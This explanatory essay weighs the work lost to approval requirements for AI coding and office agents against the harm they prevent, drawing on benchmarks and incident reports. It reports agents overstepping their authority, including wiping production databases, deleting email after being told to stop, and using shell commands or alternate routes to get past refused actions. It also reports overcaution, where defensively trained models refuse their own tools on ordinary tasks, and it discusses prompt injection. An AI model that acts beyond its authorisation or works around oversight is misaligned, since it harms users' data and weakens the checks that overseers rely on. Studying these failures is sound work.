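# Do approval requirements for AI agents cost too much and drive users to less careful providers?

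## What does the objection say?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software, such as running commands or sending email, to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an agent receives a broad goal, turns it into a plan and carries the plan out across websites, files and programs, according to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). Companies that build or use agents often set conditions on what the agents may do. For example, an agent may have to ask a person before it runs a command, or it may work only inside one folder. An autonomy gate is any condition that must hold before an agent may use a tool, hold a permission or act without asking.

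Critics object that approval requirements make useful agents slower, push users towards providers or self-run agents with fewer safeguards, and will be dropped under competitive pressure. If they are right, the requirements could do more harm than good by moving users from careful providers to careless ones.

### An agent with access to a production database

For example, a programmer at a firm that sells invoicing software might ask an AI agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong tax rate on some invoices. The agent can edit code, run commands and access the production database, which holds customers' live records. It reads the code, changes two files and runs the tests, which fail, so it tries again. Then it finds that the wrong rates are in a table in the production database, and it writes a command to change them.

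Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, divides an agent into four parts in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The model works out the next step. The scaffold, which Anthropic calls a harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop for acting repeatedly. The tools here are a code editor, a command line and a database connection. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. A permission is a standing right to take a certain kind of action, such as reading the production database without writing to it. With a read-only connection, the same model could not have changed the tax table.

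Anthropic's engineers have seen something close to this case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident log that includes an agent attempting migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, and another deleting remote branches of code after misreading an instruction. The engineers attribute both incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended. An agent can also do damage because it is mistaken about what it is acting on, or because someone has planted instructions in a file or web page it reads, an attack called prompt injection.

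The firm can also choose its supplier. The provider of a hosted model runs it and can attach gates to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing control, so the firm could put such a model in its own scaffold and set every gate itself, or none. The closer open-weight models are in quality to the best closed ones, the less the firm gives up by switching. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and describes the gap as having narrowed since.

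### The forms a gate can take

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends on its tools, from its autonomy, the extent to which it acts without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of the model's capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user at every step. Some approval requirements reduce agency and others reduce autonomy, and the two kinds impose different costs on the firm.

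The simplest gate is the approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action. Claude Code originally asked by default before every command and file change. Under that setting, the programmer would see the database command and could stop it, but she would also have had to approve two file edits and each test run. When Anthropic launched an alternative, it acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the default kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

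In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user edits or approves the whole plan before anything happens. This suits a task with dozens of small steps. It works less well when the agent discovers something halfway through, as it does with the tax table, because the programmer approved a plan that did not mention the database.

With narrower permissions, nobody has to pay attention each time the agent acts. The firm can make the database connection read-only, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated space from which it cannot reach other systems. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, meaning that each agent gets only the access its task requires. Whoever configures the system has to set up each new capability, and a task that requires the network breaks the isolation.

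In automated review, a second AI model, rather than a person, allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use automated review by default from August 2026, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, lets its reviewing model open files, because a command that runs a script reveals little about what the script contains. When Cursor's reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often look for another way. The designers chose this approach because they did not want to add another source of approval prompts.

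Some requirements apply well before an agent acts. A provider may vet customers by asking who they are and what they want the agent for before it unlocks riskier tools. Legislation may also require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing law on liability, consumer protection and cyber crime can also steer developers toward such oversight.

### Refusals and bans are something else

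Displacement means moving a task to another provider or a self-run agent because of an approval requirement. Much of the evidence that people cite for it concerns other safeguards, namely refusals and access bans. In a refusal, the model or a filter around it declines the request, and the user can't override that by approving the request. In an access ban, a government or a provider keeps people from using a model at all.

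Since the summer of 2026, critics have most often cited a case in which providers' guardrails kept a security team from using commercial AI models to investigate a break-in. In July, an autonomous agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's security team wanted to use leading commercial models to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the team did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

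Hugging Face moved a task away from hosted models because of a safeguard, so safeguards can cost providers work. But we can infer little from this case about how often approval prompts would have the same effect. Hugging Face could not do the job at all on the hosted models, whereas a programmer who gets a prompt can answer it and carry on, or turn prompts off and keep using the same product. Hugging Face also liked its new arrangement because no attacker data or credentials left its own systems, and it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider that vetted customers might have kept the work by letting a verified responder through.

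Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. A ban would remove one alternative that users might switch to from an agent that requires approvals, whether or not the approval requirements had driven them to it.

Approval requirements, refusals, vetting and bans can overlap. Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the firm. Inside the agent, this works like a refusal, although the user can still run the command by hand. Similarly, strict vetting amounts to a ban for customers who fail it.

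### Why precaution might apply to autonomy

The programmer can ignore a wrong answer in a chat window, but she may be unable to restore a table that an agent has overwritten. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that someone has to judge an agent's actions as they happen, because errors can be irreversible and developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible system. Tests of a model without its tools can also miss harmful actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared what six models wrote with what they did, and found cases in all six where a model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. Even with instructions that stressed safety, 219 such cases remained across the six models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a similar gap on 2,304 prompts, which in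 some cases reached 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. These experiments are good evidence against judging an agent safe from its chat behaviour, but they do not show whether a person at an approval prompt would catch what the tests missed.

### Three claims in one objection

The objection joins three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The *cost claim* is that gates impose a large autonomy tax, meaning useful work that is lost, delayed or made more expensive because of a gate. Establishing this would require comparing similar people doing similar tasks with and without the gate. The comparison would count finished, usable work and include time spent repairing damage that the gate would have prevented. Counting prompts is not enough, because a prompt that takes a programmer a few seconds to answer at her desk will stop the agent until morning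 if it arrives after she has gone home.

According to the *displacement claim*, users respond to approval gates by moving somewhere less safe. To support this claim, a study would have to track users before and after a gate changes. It would have to show where their tasks went, that the gate rather than price or quality caused the move, and that each use does more harm there. A survey in which programmers call the prompts annoying would not establish any of these points. A firm that switches to a provider with equal safeguards has lost no protection. If a firm's programmers stay with the same provider but turn the prompts off, that is bypass rather than displacement. Bypass has its own dangers, but it leaves the provider's other safeguards in place.

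The *competition claim* is that no provider can keep a gate alone, because rivals without one will take its customers. Evidence that providers loosened gates after losing business would support the claim. A provider that kept a strict gate for years without losing business would count against it, as would corporate buyers who insist on gates. However, a provider may also drop a gate because it has built a better one. The move from approval prompts to automated review could be a concession to impatient customers or an improvement in safety, and the announcement of a new default is not enough to tell which.

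One of these claims can be true when another is false. A gate might cost the invoicing firm a great deal, but the firm might stay because the gated model is the best one available. A gate that costs almost nothing might still irritate programmers enough that they switch providers. Providers might remove gates because they fear losing customers, even if no customer would have left. The claims also support different conclusions. If only the cost claim is true, gates are expensive protection, and the remaining question is whether the protection is worth the expense. If the competition claim is true, gates will not last long. A gate backfires while it is still in force only if the displacement claim is true and the extra harm at the less careful providers outweighs the harm that the gate prevents among users who stay.

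### Who argues what

The most direct opposition to approval requirements comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its study of millions of interactions, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), advises policymakers that rules prescribing a particular form of oversight, such as approval of every action, "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic based this on the behavior of its experienced users, who approved fewer actions one by one, let the agent run, and interrupted it more often. The company wants regulators to ask whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively.

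This position is narrower than the full objection. It accepts part of the claim about cost, doubts how well one kind of approval requirement protects users, and does not depend on users leaving for less careful providers. The evidence also doesn't establish the conclusion, because the study examined how people supervise agents and did not measure how much harm each style of supervision prevents. One of its findings favours a different kind of requirement. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample to be irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would interrupt very little.

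Andrew Ng, the AI researcher and educator who founded DeepLearning.AI, comes closer to the displacement and competition claims. In his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, written the week the news broke, he cited the Hugging Face episode as a case where closed models failed the defenders and an open one helped them. He quoted David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle: "We're only making ourselves less competitive." Ng accepts some guardrails, such as those on requests for detailed directions to harm people. His complaint is about refusals, however, and his reasoning does not carry over easily to approval gates. He compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends more on responsible use than on how it was made, and a prompt that lets the invoicing firm decide whether its agent may write to the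 database is a control on use.

Palmer's *The red flag for AI?* criticizes human approval itself. He likens it to a person walking in front of every decision, and prefers testing before deployment, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. Without these, he writes, the benefits go to "others with more sensible controls". This is a claim about competition, but the rivals who pull ahead in his account have better controls, so a customer who switched to them would not obviously be less safe.

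On the other side, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control users give up, the greater the risks to people, and they favour agents that stay partly under human control. The strongest short defence of approval requirements comes from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to require human approval before high-impact actions, and say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

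The agencies thus accept that safety may reduce efficiency but deny that this settles the matter. Their examples of actions that need a checkpoint are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records, which are far fewer than all the commands an agent runs. Even firm supporters of oversight criticize vendors' current prompts. Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that repeated approvals wear down the attention that the approval step depends on. Anthropic and the agencies could well agree that the invoicing firm's agent doesn't need approval for each test run, but that a person should look at the command that rewrites the tax table.

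## What do approval requirements cost in work?

An approval requirement can hinder work in four ways. Each request takes a person's attention. The agent sits idle until the person answers. People abandon some tasks, or never start them, because supervising the agent would take too much effort. And the requirement sometimes blocks a legitimate action, so the agent has to find another route or give up. The same requirement can have a small effect in one of these ways and a very large effect in another.

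### Fifteen minutes of attention, seven hours of waiting

Suppose the programmer at the invoicing firm answers 60 approval prompts in a day and spends 15 seconds on each, or 15 minutes in total. In the evening she starts a large job and goes home. At 1 a.m. the agent asks for permission to install a package, and she doesn't see the prompt until 8. Her answer again takes 15 seconds, but the job has been delayed seven hours, 28 times as long as she spent on all the daytime prompts.

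Fifteen seconds per prompt is a plausible assumption. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent. On set tasks, people spent an average of 23.9 seconds on 1.6 steps that they took over from the agent. On tasks they chose themselves, they spent 13.8 seconds on 0.9 steps. Both work out at about 15 seconds a step. Taking over is more work than clicking "allow", so many approvals are probably quicker. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents with fewer prompts, assumes 5 seconds per prompt. At that rate, the 60 prompts take five minutes.

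Neither figure includes the time it takes to get back to other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. A programmer who is already watching the agent has little to recover from. But if three of the 60 prompts interrupt her other work and she needs ten minutes to recover from each, she loses 30 minutes, twice the time it takes to answer all 60.

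Cutting the number of prompts doesn't necessarily save time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group reviewed each action. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but total intervention time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. Over weeks of use, that setup time would make up a smaller share of the total.

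Idle time matters more when someone is waiting for the result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied agents that organisations already use and found that the most common limit on acceptable delay was minutes. Only 5 of its 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses, and some organisations ran requests in hourly or overnight batches. If an agent has an hour to spare, a ten-minute wait for approval doesn't make the result late. But if it stops for approval at 1 a.m., while the programmer is asleep, the result won't be ready by breakfast, even though the agent had hours to finish.

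### Work that never starts, and actions wrongly refused

Abandoned and unattempted tasks are the hardest losses to measure, because activity logs contain only the tasks that somebody began. Most of the available evidence is testimony. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that had switched to Anthropic's automated review. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said the research-heavy stages of its development process had not been possible before the switch. Anthropic published these interviews to promote its product and had no reason to pick customers who saw no difference. The interviews show that some firms held work back because of prompts, but not how much work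 firms in general hold back.

Wrongful refusals are better measured, at least where a model does the reviewing. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and a slower second check of only the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%. A wrongful block usually requires only one retry.

If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a run with 1,000 of them under review would have about four wrongful blocks. These matter more when no user is present, because Anthropic's system then ends the run after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that needs a certain step will probably try several versions of it, and a reviewer that misjudged the first may well misjudge the next two. The chance of wrongly blocking three given actions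 in a row is therefore probably higher than the one in 16 million that independent errors would give.

### Counting approvals per finished task

Two measures make these costs easier to compare across agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define *human-in-the-loop load* as the total number of approvals that an agent needed over all the tasks it completed. Their second measure is *TCR@k*, where TCR stands for task completion rate. It is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

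TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) ÷ (number of all tasks)

Take ten invented tasks for the invoicing firm's agent.

| Tasks | Approvals requested per task | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 4, 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | 6 | Yes |
| 9, 10 | 5 | No |

With no approvals allowed, the agent completes only the first three tasks, so TCR@0 is 30%. With up to two approvals per task, it also completes tasks 4, 5 and 6, so TCR@2 is 60%. With no limit, it completes eight tasks, so TCR is 80%. The human-in-the-loop load is 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 13.

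The programmer would actually have answered 23 prompts, because the agent also asked for ten approvals on the two tasks it failed. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because they expect a person to notice that the agent is getting nowhere and stop it. That is reasonable, but noticing takes attention. Both measures also ignore how long the agent waited for each answer, so an approval after 15 seconds counts the same as one after seven hours.

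### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues applied the measures to AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work that researchers use to study prompt injection. They compared four agents built on the same models. The basic agent asked for approval before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The second added information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, and asks a person only if an action breaks a rule about the labels. For example, the agent could make a payment without asking if it was following its user's instructions, but had to ask once it had read a stranger's email.

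The third agent, FIDES, also hid untrusted text from the model that planned the work. The fourth, PRUDENTIA, told the planning model about the labels and rules, so that it could choose a route that needed fewer approvals. The researchers ran every test five times without attacks and assumed that a person would approve each request on a task that succeeded. These are the averages with OpenAI's GPT-5:

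| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR without limit | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with information-flow control | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Allowing the basic agent a single approval per task raised completion from 35.1% to 63.2%, which means that many of the tasks it could not finish alone needed only one approval. PRUDENTIA needed about a seventh as many approvals and still completed more tasks.

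The result was less favourable with GPT-4o, an older model, where PRUDENTIA completed 61.4% of tasks and the basic agent 72.2%. PRUDENTIA also used more computing, which cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, against 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with information-flow control. The increase is proportionally large, but small compared with the cost of a programmer's time, which is 25 cents for 15 seconds at $60 an hour.

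Earlier evaluations of defences like FIDES had found a larger loss, with up to 30% fewer completed tasks on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues attribute part of this to an uneven comparison. The earlier researchers tested the defended agent at k = 0, where every action that needs approval fails, but compared it with an undefended agent whose actions all went through. The undefended agent's score is equivalent to a TCR with no limit on approvals, as if a user had approved every action.

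With GPT-5, FIDES completes 57.1% of tasks with no approvals (k = 0), while the basic agent without a limit completes 72.3%, an apparent loss of 15 points. If a person may give one approval per task, FIDES completes 72.7% and the loss disappears. On the ten invented tasks, counting tasks that need approval as failures would likewise put the loss at 50 points, from 80% to 30%. But 13 approvals recover all five missing tasks, and at 15 seconds each they take just over three minutes.

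The uneven comparison is the right one only when nobody is there to approve anything, such as at 1 a.m., because k really is 0. The basic agent would then finish 35.1% of its tasks by morning, compared with 72.3% without the gate. A gate that takes a few minutes when someone is at the desk therefore cuts the finished work by about half when the office is empty.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that operate a web browser. On simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, the agent has to post a comment or upvote a post while the page contains an attacker's instructions. Across four models and 84 test cases, the basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals on average, because every click and every bit of typing counted as consequential. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. With OpenAI's o1 on GitLab, PRUDENTIA completed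 85.4% of tasks and the basic agent completed 62.5%, because the attacker's instructions often confused the basic agent.

WASP is an easy case for this method, though, since an agent can upvote a post without reading it. An agent that fixes a tax bug has to read error messages and files before it can decide what to do, and some of those may come from outside the firm. AgentDojo includes tasks of this kind, and PRUDENTIA still had to ask for approval there. Kolluri and colleagues also note that information-flow control can replace only the approvals that guard against attacks. If the invoicing firm wants a person to catch the agent's honest mistakes, it still has to spend time on those approvals.

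### Does removing prompts raise output by a quarter?

Benchmarks cannot measure how much work a team loses to approval requirements. The most quoted figure from real use comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that users of automated review on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes submitted for others to review). If approval prompts had caused the whole difference, they would have been reducing these teams' output by a fifth.

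But these users chose to adopt automated review. Developers with large, well-defined jobs have the most to gain from it, and they might have produced more pull requests anyway. Developers also tend to pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. Some adopters had been skipping permission checks, so the change removed no prompts for them. Anthropic did not say whether it had compared adopters with their own earlier output or with other users.

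*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of AI coding tools, gives an idea of how large this bias can be. It followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each adopter of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. The researchers also applied this method to two tools that contain no AI. In the week after people adopted one of them, Docker, which packages software, their commits (saved sets of code changes) jumped by 413%. Half a year later they were still making 23% more commits, despite the matching. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so not all of the 23% is bias. But a difference of the size that Anthropic reported can appear among adopters of a tool that has nothing to do with approvals.

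Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing the output of users before and after its change of default in August 2026. The change moved many users to automated review without their having asked for it, so self-selection would bias a comparison of their output much less. Randomly delaying the change for some of them would have given a still better estimate.

Even a true 25% gain in pull requests would not mean 25% more finished software. Demirer and colleagues found that three generations of AI tools together produced 180% more commits, 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. They attribute the smaller gain in releases to the people who still have to review, combine and release what the agents write, and who did not speed up at the same rate.

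They express this in a model where each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. When they fit it to their data on autocomplete tools, code and human effort turn out to be poor substitutes for each other. If the input to a stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If A = 1.25, meaning 25% more pull requests, the formula gives 16% more projects, and applying it again gives 11% more releases. The observed ratio for agents like Claude Code, 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, would give about 8% more releases. Both release estimates are rough, because Demirer and colleagues compared developers with and without AI tools, not agents with and without approval gates. But they suggest that counting pull requests could overstate the autonomy tax by a factor of two or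 three.

The same reasoning makes one of the four costs, the time people spend on prompts, more important. If human review is what holds up releases, an idle agent may delay nothing, because its code would only have joined the review queue. But answering prompts takes up time that people could spend on review. A firm that wants to ship more software might therefore gain more from saving its reviewers' time than from keeping its agents busy.

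### Damage from defensive training

Li and Zhao (2026) use the phrase "autonomy tax" in another sense. In *The Autonomy Tax*, they studied what happens when developers train a model to resist prompt injection by showing it examples of attacks. They gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small open-weight models with and without this training. The tasks were harmless, but the researchers added attack-like phrases to some of the data the agents read.

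Some of the trained models became much worse at ordinary work. Mistral-7B completed 50.5% of the tasks before training, 14.4% after a method called StruQ and 1.0% after one called SecAlign. The failures often began before the agent had read any outside data. The SecAlign versions refused to use their tools in nearly half of all first steps. One of them, when asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, replied that it could not access files, though it had a tool for that. The scaffold treated each refusal as an error and tried again until the agent reached its limit of ten steps.

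Other models lost less performance. Llama-3-8B went from completing 86.6% of tasks to 63.9% with SecAlign and 80.4% with StruQ. The StruQ version failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but evidently recovered from most of those failures. Meta SecAlign, a later version Meta trained on the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, completed 85.6%, only one point below the Llama-3-8B baseline. So the loss depends heavily on how developers do the training. Li and Zhao expect their findings to hold for larger models, but they tested none with more than 8 billion parameters, and today's leading agents run on far more capable models.

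The study suggests that replacing approvals with a hardened model can also reduce how much work gets done. Approval requirements did not cause the losses described here, because the programmer has nothing to approve when training has taught a model to refuse its own tools.

### Which tasks bear most of the cost

For most requests to a coding agent, an approval prompt adds little work. In the real sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) collected, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine out of ten took less than a minute and a half. The user is usually still at the keyboard and may well step in even without an approval requirement. Users in these sessions interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work after half of their messages.

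Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because each action adds another chance of a stop. If each action has a probability p of needing approval, independently of the others, an agent completes n actions without stopping with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that is 82% for a task of 20 actions and less than 1% for a task of 500. A rule that covered only irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of those in Anthropic's sample, would still stop a run of 500 actions about four times on average. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending email or releasing software, so many long runs would have no stops and a few would have many.

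Running several agents at once multiplies the approval requests one person has to answer. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he usually keeps three or four sessions open at once. If each of four agents asked for approval every ten minutes, he would get a prompt every two and a half minutes on average and could hardly concentrate on anything else.

Approval requirements cause the largest losses of work when nobody is there to answer the prompts. The same engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. If it had stopped for approval at 11, he would have lost most of that night's work. At Gusto, by contrast, a cloud engineer works with agents in bursts of about twenty minutes. He prefers automated review because it is faster, but he switches to checking each action by hand when a session touches production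 systems. He is at his desk during that work, so the agent waits only while he reads each command.

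## How much harm do approval requirements prevent?

How much harm an approval requirement prevents depends on how many harmful actions agents attempt, what share of them reach a reviewer, and what share of those the reviewer stops. Programmers who answer dozens of prompts in a session appear to stop a very small share of the harmful actions they review.

### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, like one agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. It may be mistaken about what it is acting on, or it may be following a prompt injection. Finally, it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The engineers wrote that they did not see this last case in practice, but that was before an autonomous agent broke into Hugging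 Face's systems in July 2026.

A person at an approval prompt is well placed to catch an agent's overeagerness and mistakes, because she knows what she asked for and which database matters. She is less likely to catch an attacker or a misaligned model, because either may choose a command that looks routine.

### Agents that had instructions to wait

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds programs from written requests, destroyed more than 1,200 records in a production database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of the damage overeager agents can do. The user had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but nothing enforced that instruction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the loss to permissions that let the agent write to production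 systems during a development task. In 2026, a Cursor agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS and a backup on the same volume, with no confirmation prompt beforehand.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent probably lost her instruction when it condensed the material to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails and continued after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026).

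In each case the software let the agent act without a person's approval, so the incidents are evidence against relying on instructions. They are also cases where real approval prompts were especially likely to help, because Yue and the Replit user had both forbidden the action in advance and would probably have refused it if prompted.

Such failures are common among reported accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its memory. A better model might follow more instructions, but not those missing from its memory. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

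Harmful actions can also get past approval requirements that are in place. In 77 of the reports, an agent used the command line to do something that the rules on its other tools did not cover. For example, an agent that may not delete a file with its file editor can often delete it with a command. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, said that agents look for another way after a user refuses a request. A refusal therefore stops one action but may not prevent the same result.

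### How often agents exceed their authority

Public reports cannot show how often agents overstep, because nobody reports the times they don't. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina therefore built a test, described in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They expanded 44 real cases of agents exceeding a user's authorization into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but it oversteps if it posts a reply through the user's account. The test environment made both actions possible.

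The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three scaffolds. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

The tasks recreate situations that had already tempted agents to overstep, so the one-in-five rate does not apply to everyday tasks. Some of the oversteps were harmless, such as reacting to the user's own pull request. But 63% of them, or about 12% of all runs, occurred in tasks where the forbidden action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy.

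Most of the risk in this test did not depend on an attacker. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Defences against prompt injection would therefore leave much of that risk in place.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, and an agent that asks may be more careful in other ways. The user was also simulated and instructed to refuse any overstep the agent proposed. A mandatory approval requirement would cover actions that these agents never asked about, but a real reviewer would refuse fewer of the oversteps.

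An agent's scaffold can affect its behavior more than its model does. Qu and colleagues gave 500 harmless coding tasks to four agent products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that stops to ask before continuing. Averaged across models, OpenHands also completed more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% versus 69.9%). Some of the gap in unauthorized actions may come from other differences between the products, such as their built-in instructions. The runs were also automated, so they show what happens when an agent is ready to stop and ask, but don't measure how well people answer.

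A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), reports that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led to unauthorized actions. Its closeness to the 19.2% figure is partly coincidence, since *SNARE*'s scenarios were designed to bring out overeager behaviour. Together, the tests show that in the wrong circumstances, current agents take unauthorized actions often enough for a reviewer to have some to catch.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

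In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest study of whether people catch dangerous commands in approval prompts, to support making automated review the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

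The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gave the number of commands that only one of the two had stopped, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
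| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, about 5%. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 between them, or 89.6%. On these figures, a person who answers every prompt adds very little to automated review. A person who saw only a few selected prompts might add more, but the study did not test that.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

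Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and it chose the commands and decided what to publish. The testers were not protecting their own code and lost nothing by approving a bad command, whereas a programmer at the invoicing firm who approves one may spend the weekend restoring customers' records. So 13.6% is probably too low for people guarding systems they care about. Anthropic also did not say whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing was not random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not.

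The testers also had an easier job because they knew they were being evaluated and because the commands were clearly dangerous. In real work, a harmful command may be hard to recognize. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain anything. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of their 290 reports.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant approvals do not make people behave safely. But he pointed out that automated review still let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with programmers working on their own projects.

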